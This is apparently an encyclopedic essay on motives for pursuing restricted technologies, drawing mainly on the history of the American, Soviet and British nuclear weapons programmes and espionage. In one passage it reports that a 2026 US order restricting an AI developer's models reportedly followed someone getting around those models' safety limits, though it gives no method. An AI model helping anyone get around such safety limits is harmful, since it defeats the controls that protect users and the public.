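# Why states, firms and individuals pursue restricted technologies: fear, national pride, economic interest and curiosity

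## Restricted technologies and the motives for seeking them

A technology is restricted when its holder, a law or a treaty deliberately limits who may have or use it. Nuclear weapons are the best-known example, but governments have also at times restricted strong encryption, precise satellite navigation, advanced computer chips and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some of the states, firms and people who are shut out accept the limit. Others try to build, buy, copy or break into the technology, sometimes at great expense, and sometimes after showing little interest in it while they could still get it. Their reasons matter for policy because a restriction that makes outsiders want a technology more may end up spreading it.

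The word "deliberately" excludes many cases where nobody has refused anything, such as when a country has no chip industry because the factories cost too much. Denial is narrower than restriction and means refusing a technology to a particular state, firm or person. For example, a licensing rule restricts a chip for every foreign buyer, but only buyers whose applications fail are denied it.

### Kinds of restriction and kinds of pursuit

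Secrecy limits what outsiders know, as when the United States hid its wartime work on the atomic bomb. Export controls are laws that require a government licence to supply goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. In the 1990s the United States applied them to strong encryption, which it classed as a munition. Under a treaty ban, states promise one another to forgo a technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, though a member may leave on three months' notice by citing its supreme national interest, as Sagan (1996) points out in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*

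With a withheld service, the holder keeps the technology, runs it for customers and can stop their access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required the American AI developer Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

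That order was legally an export control but in effect withheld a service. The categories therefore overlap, though they fail in different ways. Encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software, and the US government had removed most of its controls on it by 2000. The customer of a service keeps no copy, and the owner can end the service in days, but every customer then knows the risk of depending on it.

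Those who refuse to accept a restriction can pursue the technology in four broad ways: independent development, copying or theft, purchase, and breaking a technical lock. The gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas to separate out the isotope suitable for weapons, has spread in the first three ways. More than a dozen countries, including Italy and Sweden, developed it independently, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview with the nuclear scientist Scott Kemp. Pakistan started with copied or stolen designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan brought home from the Netherlands, and Libya bought the technology through Khan's network. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces this spread onward to Iran and North Korea. A technical lock is a safeguard inside a product that the user already has or can reach. Woodward and Rogoyski cite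 reports that the June 2026 order was issued because someone had found a way around the safety limits on Anthropic's models.

A developer can copy some of an AI model's ability without access to its files by training another, usually weaker, model on its answers. This is called distillation.

The route to a technology also affects what the pursuer ends up with. Kemp names Libya as a state held back by its political and bureaucratic institutions. It had trouble running a research programme and could not buy one. Most countries that developed their own centrifuges could have gone on towards a bomb but did not, and Kemp thinks they were content to have the option. Seeking a technology is therefore poor evidence that the pursuer wants to put it to its most dangerous use.

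### The motives

Security is the wish to be safe from attack, or from pressure by someone who holds the technology. It depends on beliefs about rivals, which can be wrong. A perceived gap is a lead that decision-makers believe a rival has or will soon have, whether or not it exists. Such a belief can set off a crash programme, a state effort to get a technology as soon as possible despite high cost and waste, often by pursuing several methods at once.

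Economic gain covers a firm's sales, a government's hope for an industry of its own and the cash that a spy takes home.

National pride is the value a people or its leaders place on their country having achieved something itself, while prestige is the standing other states grant it for the achievement. O'Neill writes in *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige* that a party has prestige when the members of a group generally believe it has some desirable quality, and this belief gives it perceived power among them. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* adds that each member must also think the others believe it has the quality. This makes a sharp threshold, such as the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states, very important to prestige, because everyone can see that everyone else saw the country cross it.

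Drawing on the South African (Boer) War, Mercer (2017) argues in *The Illusion of International Prestige* that policymakers judge their country's standing by their own pride and shame, and discount the prestige of other countries. If this holds beyond that war, leaders who believe they are gaining prestige abroad are mostly just feeling proud themselves.

A laboratory, an air force or a political party may gain from a programme whether or not the country does, but governments seldom give such interests as a motive. Sagan, who sorts the causes of nuclear programmes into security, domestic politics and norms, describes scientists who favour a new weapon because the work is technically exciting and keeps bringing money and prestige to their laboratories. They find or create sponsors in the military, and the coalition encourages people to see the foreign threat as extreme, so the public hears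 an argument about security.

Curiosity is the wish to find out whether something can be done or what lies behind a barrier. Principle is the belief that the restriction is wrong or that some cause justifies defying it.

States usually pursue restricted technologies for security, pride and the interests of their institutions, and economic gain matters more when the technology has large civilian uses. Firms pursue them mainly for economic gain, which includes not losing a supplier. Curiosity and principle mostly motivate individuals. An organisation may employ curious people, but it has to justify its budget on other grounds.

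The best count of individual motives is in Herbig (2017), *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, which coded the motives of 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, including leakers and violators of export controls. Money was the sole or main motive for 102, divided loyalties (a commitment to another country or cause) for 52, and resentment, usually over treatment at work, for 27. Thrill-seeking was the main motive for only two, though it was more often a secondary one. Money was the main motive for 63 per cent of those who began in the 1980s but only 37 per cent of those who began from 1990 on, when divided loyalties were close behind at 35 per cent.

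These people mostly supplied secrets to somebody else, and the count leaves out anyone who escaped notice. It is a fair guide to who sells or gives away a restricted technology, but a poor one to who tinkers with it. The popular scheme of money, ideology, coercion and ego has the same bias and omits curiosity. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces that scheme to the memoir of a defector from the KGB, the Soviet security service.

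### Why stated motives are weak evidence

Officials have an interest in saying that their choices served the nation. Sagan complains that scholars too often work backwards from a decision to build a weapon to the foreign threat that "must" have caused it. Sometimes leaders don't explain their decisions at all. The scientists who pushed for India's 1974 nuclear test concede that they cannot know Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's reasons, because she never stated them. Ogilvie-White (1996) adds that official documents are scarce, and that analysts rely on the nuclear-weapon states whose governments have been more open, then apply the conclusions to other states.

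Individuals' accounts of their own motives are no more reliable. Herbig warns that spies, once caught, come to see their past intentions more favourably. She prefers evidence from the time of the crime but admits that for some offenders only their later accounts exist. Her coders worked from published sources and interviewed no one, so they had to use their judgement to rank one motive above another.

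Leaders' conduct is harder to fake than their stated motives. The evidence includes whom they consulted, how much they spent and how fast, and whether they would have accepted a substitute. A state that mainly wants safety should at least be interested in a strong ally's protection, while one driven mainly by pride may turn down a finished product and build a worse one itself. Sagan applies this kind of reasoning to India, which neither began a crash programme nor consistently sought a nuclear ally after China's first nuclear test. Such evidence can show only that a motive fits badly, not which of the remaining motives drove the decision.

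### A simple account of the choice

Economists have a standard way of setting out decisions like these. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view offenders have much the same basic motivation as everyone else, and what differs is their benefits and costs. Carried over to restricted technologies, many of which an actor may pursue quite lawfully, the rule is that an actor tries if

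p(S + M + P + K) − C − qL > 0

S, M, P and K are the values of the security, money, pride and knowledge that success would bring, and p is the chance of success, between 0 and 1. C is the cost of the attempt, including the value of what else the resources could have done, and the actor bears it even if the attempt fails. q is the chance of punishment, and L is the loss it would bring. Leaving the technology alone has a value of zero.

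The formula has no terms for two of the motives, the interests of domestic institutions and principle. For a domestic institution, the calculation can be redone with the institution's own money and pride in the bracket and a much smaller C, since taxpayers bear most of the cost. A programme can therefore be worthwhile for its advocates even when it is a loss for the state. Principle would need an extra term. For someone who values the act of defiance itself, that term belongs outside the bracket, because they get that value even if the attempt fails. The same is true of part of the pleasure of curiosity.

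Take an invented state that is deciding whether to develop for itself a technology it now imports. The units are arbitrary.

| | Imports flow | After denial | After denial, with costlier development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security (S) | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Money (M) | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Pride (P) | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Knowing (K) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected gain, p(S + M + P + K) | 10 | 44 | 44 |
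| Cost (C) | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Expected punishment (qL) | 0 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
| Result | −20 | +2 | −18 |

While a state can import a technology, it already gets most of the benefits. Making its own version would add only a little safety, revenue and pride, and an expected gain of 10 does not justify spending 30. If the supplier cuts the state off, a domestic version would restore everything it has lost, so S and M rise sharply.

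P also rises, because the refusal feels like an insult. Barnhart (2013) gives some support for this step, finding that states which have recently been publicly humiliated are more likely to pay for prestige. However, her cases are the Scramble for Africa and the Cold War arms race, and a refused licence is a milder insult than the humiliations involved in those.

Development has also become harder. The state can no longer get foreign parts and advice, so its chance of success drops and its cost rises to 40. It also now faces some risk of punishment. Developing is still better than staying out by 2, so the state goes ahead. If the denial raises the cost to 60 instead, which is above the break-even cost of 42, the state stays out.

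Denial raises both the cost of developing a technology at home and the prize for succeeding, so its effect depends on which rises more. Suppliers face a problem when a control is strict enough to end reliable imports but too loose to make development at home very hard. Kemp told MIT News that the technical barrier to centrifuges slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering caught up. With such progress, a cost that starts at 60 can gradually fall below 42 while the prize stays the same.

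The formula organizes the account but doesn't measure anything. Nobody can observe S, and the numbers are invented, so choosing different ones could make denial succeed or backfire. The terms are also less separate than the plus signs suggest. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, which compares several national cases, concludes that security considerations themselves shape domestic politics and norms.

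Hymans (2006) raises a deeper objection in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*. He argues that the consequences of going nuclear are so uncertain that no leader can decide by ordinary cost-benefit calculation, and that those who choose the bomb do so out of fear and pride and regard it as an absolute necessity. If he is right, such leaders are not weighing C at all, so a very large S and P would not capture how they decide, and raising C will delay them without changing their minds.

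### Supply-side and demand-side measures

Supply-side measures, such as export controls, secrecy and prosecution, make a technology harder to get. In the formula, they lower p or raise C, q or L. Doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect in the formula as doubling the penalty, but Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly expect the chance of conviction to deter more.

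A demand-side measure reduces the desire for a technology by lowering S, M or P. A security guarantee is a promise by a stronger state to defend another. Benefit sharing means giving others part of the gains from a technology, or use of it, often in return for restraint. An access guarantee is a binding promise not to cut off permitted users without agreed cause. In the example, a security guarantee that halved S after the denial, from 40 to 20, would change the result from +2 to −6 without changing the cost of development. If the state believed an access guarantee, it would stay in the first column.

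Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American nuclear specialists have been divided since 1945 over whether the supply side or the demand side deserves more effort. Hymans supports the demand side by pointing out that only about a fifth of the states that could have built nuclear weapons had done so. The capacity had spread long before international inspections gained much credibility, so in his view a shortage of means cannot explain the restraint. Kemp reaches a similar conclusion on engineering grounds in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, arguing that if states can now make weapons material secretly and by themselves, institutions that police technology will not be enough.

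Both arguments are based on the case of nuclear weapons, which bring their owners little money and which most governments turned out not to want. They are less reliable for a technology with a large M, where demand may be high almost everywhere and a supply-side measure has more demand to hold back.

Supply and demand also affect each other. Scholars used to study them separately, but Chicago Policy Review's *Advancing the Study of Nuclear (Non)proliferation* describes a shift towards studying how the states involved respond to one another. Woodward and Rogoyski's main example is satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and they argue that the mere possibility drove allies and rivals to build their own systems, Galileo in Europe and BeiDou in China, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They expect a similar rush to build sovereign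 AI, meaning AI capability that a state can keep using without another state's permission. Their article is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and their GPS example has a flaw that Sagan criticised. The programmes followed a threat, but that sequence does not show whether states feared being cut off or wanted a space industry.

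## 1939 to 1949: Fear of a rival's bomb and the first crash programmes

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms, a process physicists soon named fission, and published the result. Within months scientists in several countries were asking whether fission could sustain itself and release energy on a large scale. Nobody had yet restricted this research. Over the next ten years the United States and then the Soviet Union built atomic bombs through crash programmes. Each did so because it believed a rival had the bomb or soon would, though only the Soviet Union was right.

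### The fear of a German bomb

In the summer of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a warning to President Roosevelt. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) wrote that scientists would almost certainly achieve a chain reaction in uranium soon, and that a powerful new bomb was conceivable but much less certain. His only evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and that the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, had a post at the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American work. He did not claim that Germany was building a bomb. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and help find money for experiments.

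The letter reached Roosevelt in October and had a small effect. Smyth's official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, published in 1945, describes a Uranium Committee that met informally and recommended getting 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for measurements. Officials had heard the warning about Germany but had little reason to think anyone could finish a bomb during the war.

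The MAUD Committee (1941), which the British government had set up to study whether a bomb was possible, reported that it had begun with more scepticism than belief but now thought a bomb practicable, with material for the first one ready by the end of 1943. It knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to secure heavy water, though it no longer thought heavy water important for a bomb. It was more worried by its own success, since any capable physicist was likely to think of the same approach. It was therefore inferring a German programme largely from what British physicists had worked out. Its case for the bomb did not depend entirely on Germany, however. It also argued that the work would be worth doing even if the war ended first, because no nation "would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon.

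The report went to Washington in the summer of 1941. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it encouraged the Americans who wanted a larger programme and reminded them that much of a leading Berlin institute had been working on uranium since the spring of 1940. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, asked a committee of scientists to look at the question again, partly to verify the British results, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The committee reported in November that fission explosives might become the main factor in military action within a few years (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). Roosevelt had already told Bush in October to explore the idea.

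### Several methods at once

The hard part was producing enough of the explosive material. By May 1942 the project's leaders had five methods, three for separating uranium and two for making plutonium, and they couldn't tell which would work soonest. James Conant, Bush's deputy, argued against dropping any of them, since they might unknowingly keep a slower method and discard a faster one. The programme, soon known as the Manhattan Project, later abandoned one of the separation methods and added another. It built full-sized factories before anyone had shown that their processes would run reliably.

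Trying five methods at once would be wasteful in peacetime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each method has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding in time and that the chances are independent. The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is then 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. If each method costs c and success is worth V, one method is worth trying when V is more than 2.5c. Paying for the other four makes sense only when 0.52V is more than 4c, so V must be more than about 7.7c. Duplication therefore makes sense only for someone who values success very highly and cannot wait to see whether the first method fails, as was true of a government that believed Hitler might get the bomb first.

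The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945 and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. The MAUD Committee had estimated £5 million, or about $20 million, for a separation plant. The two figures do not cover the same work, but a gap that wide suggests that nobody could judge the cost well when the decision was made.

### After the German threat had gone

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how close Germany was to a bomb. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg and found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, whose post in Berlin had worried Einstein. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was still doing laboratory research. The historian David Holloway cites an estimate that the whole German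 project involved about 1,000 people (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). When Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked in 1942 what resources a bomb would need, the physicist Werner Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists weren't serious.

Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg miscalculated, lacked interest or held back. The belief in a German lead has also persisted. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article in the CIA's own journal, describes Heisenberg as on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, a claim that does not fit what Goudsmit found.

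Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the work in Britain and then moved to Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. He wanted the bomb only to deter Germany from using one, as he explained in a 1985 article quoted in *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005). In an interview quoted in the biographical study *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he had been unhappy for some time but stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. He resigned once he learned that they had given up. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds after it became clear that Germany would fail.

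Rotblat's conduct matches his stated motive unusually well. If he had been working mainly out of curiosity, late 1944 would have been the worst time to leave, only months before scientists learned whether the bomb worked. In the same 1985 article, he wrote that the most common reason colleagues gave him for staying was simple scientific curiosity about whether the predictions would come true. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. This is one man's recollection after forty years, and he was explaining why others had not left as he did, so it cannot establish how common each reason was.

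The best-known evidence for curiosity as a motive comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. In 1954 he told the board deciding whether he could keep his security clearance that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He added that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success, and that this was how it had happened with the atomic bomb.

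He was mainly explaining how his view had changed on a different and far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee he chaired had unanimously opposed a crash programme to build it. The committee thought an all-out effort had a better than even chance of success, but Oppenheimer told the board that the members objected because they disliked the weapon. By 1951 new ideas had made the project much more attractive technically, and he doubted that the committee would have written in the same tone if it had known of them in 1949.

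Oppenheimer's own chronology makes his remark about a "sweet" problem weak evidence that curiosity was the motive. The committee dropped its moral objections in January 1950, when President Truman ordered the work to proceed. The technical outlook remained poor for more than a year afterwards, so the committee had stopped arguing out of deference to the president before the problem became "sweet". Oppenheimer also had a reason to describe events this way, because his accusers were suggesting that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb.

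He said that every directive he received on the wartime project stressed urgency, that he had information about German work on fission, and that in the early days it was enough for the staff to think they had a job to do. He said that by the spring of 1945, with Germany beaten and success nearly certain, they felt both hope and anxiety about what would follow. He did not think anybody had opposed making the bomb.

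Fear explains why the government began the project and paid for it on such a scale. Curiosity helps explain why talented people stayed, but it would never have been enough to get the factories built. By late 1944 the project also had momentum, some of it rational. Most of the cost, C in the earlier formula, had already been spent and could not be recovered. Only the remaining cost counted, so a much smaller security benefit was enough to justify finishing, and the war with Japan supplied one. Less rational pressures also favoured finishing, since officials who had spent $2 billion in secret would eventually have to show Congress something for it. The surviving evidence doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed.

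### Silence as a clue

The United States and Britain hid the project from the Soviet Union, their ally, as well as from Germany, but the secrecy itself helped reveal that the project existed. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had been urging a return to nuclear research without success when he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on the subject. According to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. Physicists usually publish quickly and respond to one another's work, so the sudden lack of papers in a busy field suggested that someone was hiding research, though it didn't reveal how to make anything.

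The silence's influence on the government is less certain. The reviewer doubts that anyone can say whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's scientific head, reportedly made the stronger claim that the lack of any American response to a discovery Flerov had published helped convince the Soviets. The source for this is a blog by the science bookseller Ptak, which draws on a later American book.

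Moscow also had much better evidence, because one of its agents in London had obtained the MAUD report, which arrived in October 1941. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit such intelligence with overturning the Soviet assumption that a bomb was far off. Holloway agrees that it mattered but finds that the government did nothing with the report at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because the London material seemed too good. Stalin did not sign an order for research until September 1942, after information about German work had arrived by another route.

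The result was a small programme. Its scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, doubted that it would help in the war and had trouble recruiting anyone. By early 1945 it employed perhaps 1,000 people, about as many as the German project, and in May he and Beria asked for only another 400 for his laboratory. Stalin's government still had not begun a crash programme, though it had known for years that its allies were building a bomb.

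### Stalin's decision

The United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August Stalin signed a decree creating a special committee to run the atomic project and a new administration to build its plants. Like the Americans, the Soviets pursued every production path at once. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million people and left the west of the country in ruins. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people.

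Stalin left no full explanation of why he pursued the bomb. Three Soviet officials who were with him at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 later wrote that he spoke there of speeding up the work, but witnesses disagree even about how he replied when Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon. His conduct is better evidence, because he had received reports on the American project and an approximate date for its first test, yet ordered the huge expansion only after the Americans had used the bomb. Holloway has found no sign that Stalin knew they planned to use it, and thinks the attack and the scale of the destruction shocked him.

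Stalin feared that the United States would use the bomb to get its way in negotiations, and James Byrnes, the US secretary of state, did hope to use it like that. Stalin did not expect an immediate attack, because he saw the Americans sending their soldiers home. He expected the next great war in twenty or thirty years, and his investment in rockets, radar and jet engines is consistent with that. He decided to build a bomb quickly and meanwhile to act as though the American one did not impress him.

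The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had wanted the Americans to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, hoping that both sides would treat it as a common danger. Holloway was sympathetic to this view when he began his research but later gave it up. He believes Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case, though telling him might have reduced the mistrust that followed. The two governments did not discuss the bomb in any substance until June 1946, when talks opened on the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control.

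The United States was also trying to keep the Soviet Union short of uranium. Groves claimed in December 1945 to control about 90 per cent of the world's supply of uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. It found large deposits in its occupation zone in Germany in 1946, and elsewhere it mined ore that was often only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. About half of the 600,000 people in the 1951 count were prospecting or mining. Some of that labour would have been necessary anyway, but the figure shows how much labour a determined government will use to get round a restriction on supply.

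### The American forecast

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, a CIA report had given mid-1953 as the most probable date.

Steury traces the error through three years of estimates. In October 1946 the agency expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely. Further analysis had made the forecast more precise but less accurate. The analysts relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore. An informant at a factory in East Germany then supplied shipping records for a material used in processing uranium. The quantities shipped implied a programme far larger than the known ore could support, but the analysts trusted the surveys. British intelligence, working from similar assumptions about ore, forecast January 1951.

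The analysts had also based their timetable on the Manhattan Project. Steury objects that this left out what the Soviet Union gained from published information, spies and captured German scientists, and from knowing that a bomb would work.

Some of the intelligence was sound. The 1948 text in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* includes a report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed in 1947 by the lack of progress. That agrees with Holloway's account. Kurchatov had first promised results in 1947, and Beria then had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date. The bomb came about two years after that date, which was still years earlier than Washington had expected.

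American officials had thus overestimated Germany and underestimated the Soviet Union. Both times they had little direct evidence and reasoned from their own experience, assuming that German physicists would get as far as British and American ones, and that Soviet engineers would need as long as American ones. Some officials were afraid even in the years of complacent forecasts. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes how Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission pressed for a way to detect Soviet tests to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". The detection system was ready just in time, and Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September.

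### What the spies contributed

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union its most valuable information about the bomb. He supplied measurements of plutonium that Soviet scientists could not yet make because they had none of the metal. He also supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which they copied for their first bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at the same laboratory, independently passed on information about the same weapon, so Moscow could check one source against the other.

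Historians and participants disagree about how much time espionage saved the Soviet programme. A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that it had saved at least eighteen months, while many Russian scientists put the gain at a year at most. Each estimate depends on what the writer thinks was holding the work up. A borrowed design saves a great deal of time if design is the slowest step, but the Soviet programme was also short of uranium, its first production reactor had to shut down for a long period, and enriched uranium did not arrive until 1951. Kurchatov thought that a hundred tons of uranium oxide, found hidden in a German town, had saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Soviet physicists had also done good early work, and Holloway believes they could have built a bomb without the intelligence, only more slowly.

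Stolen information could also mislead. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* explains that Fuchs's reports on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb prompted Soviet interest in the weapon, but that the approach did not work and Soviet scientists pursued it until 1954.

National pride has made the dispute harder to settle. Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from, and many believed for decades that they had solved the problems themselves. When the archives opened, scientists and former intelligence officers fought bitterly over the credit. Holloway saw the quarrel as part of a larger question about whether Russia could create things itself or was condemned to borrow from the West. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) found people in the former Soviet republics looking back on the bomb with "guarded pride". We can learn from this what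 the bomb came to mean, but very little about why Stalin wanted it.

Neither Fuchs nor Hall seems to have acted for money. Fuchs was a communist. When he confessed to British investigators in January 1950, he said he had trusted Soviet policy completely and had believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to death. He had therefore not hesitated to hand over what he knew, although he had since come to disapprove of much that the Soviet government did.

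Hall was 19 when he approached Soviet agents in 1944, and he never stood trial. He explained himself publicly only in the 1990s, after the release of decoded Soviet telegrams exposed him. He said he had feared an American monopoly of the bomb, especially if a depression followed the war, and in his seventies he still thought his younger self had been broadly right. Hall also had left-wing sympathies, but his argument about monopoly did not depend on loyalty to Moscow. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, defended his part in similar terms, writing that the world was safer with more than one nuclear power.

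Fuchs gave his reasons to people who could prosecute him, and Hall had half a century to make his sound better, so Herbig's warning about spies' later accounts applies to both. Hall's timing does support his account to a degree, because he volunteered while the Soviet Union was an ally and before anyone had a bomb, when the danger he described was still in the future.

### The conditions of a crash programme

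The two successful programmes had four things in common: a perceived gap with a rival, a belief that the weapon was feasible, a leader who could override other claims on money and labour, and a tolerance of waste. Each of the smaller efforts lacked at least one of these.

| | Perceived gap | Thought feasible | Leader put it first | Tolerated waste | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1939–40 | Yes, German | Doubtful | No | No | A committee and small purchases |
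| United States, from 1942 | Yes, German, but mistaken | Yes | Yes | Yes | Crash programme |
| Germany, 1942 | Little sign of one | Not in time for the war | No | No | About 1,000 people |
| Soviet Union, 1942–45 | Yes, from intelligence | Probably | No | No | Laboratory research |
| Soviet Union, from August 1945 | Yes, and real | Proven | Yes | Yes | Crash programme |

The German entry for a perceived gap is based partly on secret British recordings of captured German physicists. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima, which suggests that he had not been worried about an American lead.

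Britain feared Germany, believed the MAUD report and had Churchill's approval, but in the middle of the war it had no industry to spare and ended up joining the American project. The list of conditions should therefore also include wealth, or the power to take labour from everything else, as Stalin did. Because the list was drawn up to fit only a few cases, it is a guide to what to look for rather than a tested theory.

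Stalin knew of the American project for years but kept his own small, so knowing that a rival is ahead is not enough to start a crash programme. A leader who can override everyone else can also judge badly. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but couldn't read the score. Beria had to ask someone who had seen an American test whether the Soviet explosion had looked the same.

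Before July 1945, every government that considered building a bomb had to allow for the possibility that it would not work. Hiroshima removed that doubt for everybody, and secrecy could not restore it. A rival's successful demonstration makes a technology more desirable and also improves followers' odds of success, because they know that at least one approach works. Denying them access also makes the technology more desirable, but harder to obtain.

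Sometimes a rival's announcement is enough to make a state speed up its own work. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists advised Beria that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible, and he did nothing. After the Soviet atomic test, American advocates of a hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviet Union might already be ahead, and on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would develop one. Before the end of February Beria had sent Stalin two decrees to speed up the Soviet work. His covering letter explained that the weapon would be difficult and expensive but that the enemy was going to have it, and Stalin signed both decrees at once.

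## 1946 to 1969: National pride in the British, French and Chinese bombs and the Moon race

The United States and the Soviet Union had built their bombs out of fear of a rival. Britain, France and China, the next three countries to build one, also had enemies to fear. But a stronger ally had refused to help each of them, and their leaders talked about standing and independence as well as defence. In the same years the United States spent heavily on reaching the Moon, which had almost no military value. Pride is evident in all four programmes, but it is harder to tell how much it mattered, because governments seeking safety and governments seeking admiration will often build the same thing.

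### Britain loses its partner

British scientists had helped persuade the Americans that a bomb was feasible and then worked on it with them. At Quebec in 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed that neither country would use the weapon without the other's consent, and Churchill gave his consent on 1 July 1945. British ministers therefore thought of the bomb as partly theirs.

In August 1946 the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which forbade the sharing of nuclear information even with close allies. *What's the Context?* (2022), an article on the British government's history blog, gives several reasons for the ban. American officials hoped to use their monopoly as leverage with the Soviet Union, the military wanted exclusive control, and a British scientist in Canada had just turned out to be a Soviet agent. Officials also knew that Britain, whose scientists were returning from the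 Manhattan Project, was the next most likely country to build a bomb, and they did not think it was in their interest to help.

In October 1946 a British cabinet committee called GEN 75 discussed a plant for enriching uranium. The economic ministers objected to the cost. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, replied that Britain must have the thing whatever it cost, and added, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." He is also supposed to have said that he did not want any later foreign secretary to put up with the way his American counterpart had just talked to him.

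Bevin's remark is the most famous evidence of pride in the British programme, but it is fairly weak evidence. *The Nuclear Certificate*, the opening essay in a collection of British cabinet papers, points out that the remark appears nowhere in the minutes. It comes from Michael Perrin, an adviser at the meeting, who repeated it on television in 1982. A smaller group of ministers formally decided to develop the weapon on 8 January 1947, and Bevin is much more measured in the minutes of that meeting. He argues that Britain cannot accept an American monopoly, that other countries may build the bomb too, and that without an effective international ban Britain must have its own.

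That argument had some force. NATO was still more than two years away, and no treaty obliged the United States to defend Britain. Clement Attlee, the prime minister, had been asking President Truman for cooperation and international control since August 1945 and had received little more than soothing replies. The country could not afford the programme, and the ministers responsible for spending were not at the January meeting. *What's the Context?* concludes that vulnerability and a wish for independence outweighed the economic case against the programme.

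Quinlan, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Defence from 1988 to 1992, introduces the same collection of papers. He finds a practical concern for prestige in them, as ministers wanted other countries to keep taking Britain seriously. He sees hardly any trace of the idea that a great nation should never ultimately trust anyone else. But the officials who wrote the papers kept emotion out of them and omitted Bevin's remark about the Union Jack, so the scarcity of pride in them is poor evidence that ministers felt little of it.

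National pride was more evident in 1954, when Churchill's cabinet decided to build a hydrogen bomb. The French writer Raymond Aron guessed that Britain was seeking a "certificate of grandeur", the modern equivalent of a fleet or an empire. *The Nuclear Certificate* finds that Britain's military chiefs and Churchill made very much this case in private.

### How acquisition reopened the door

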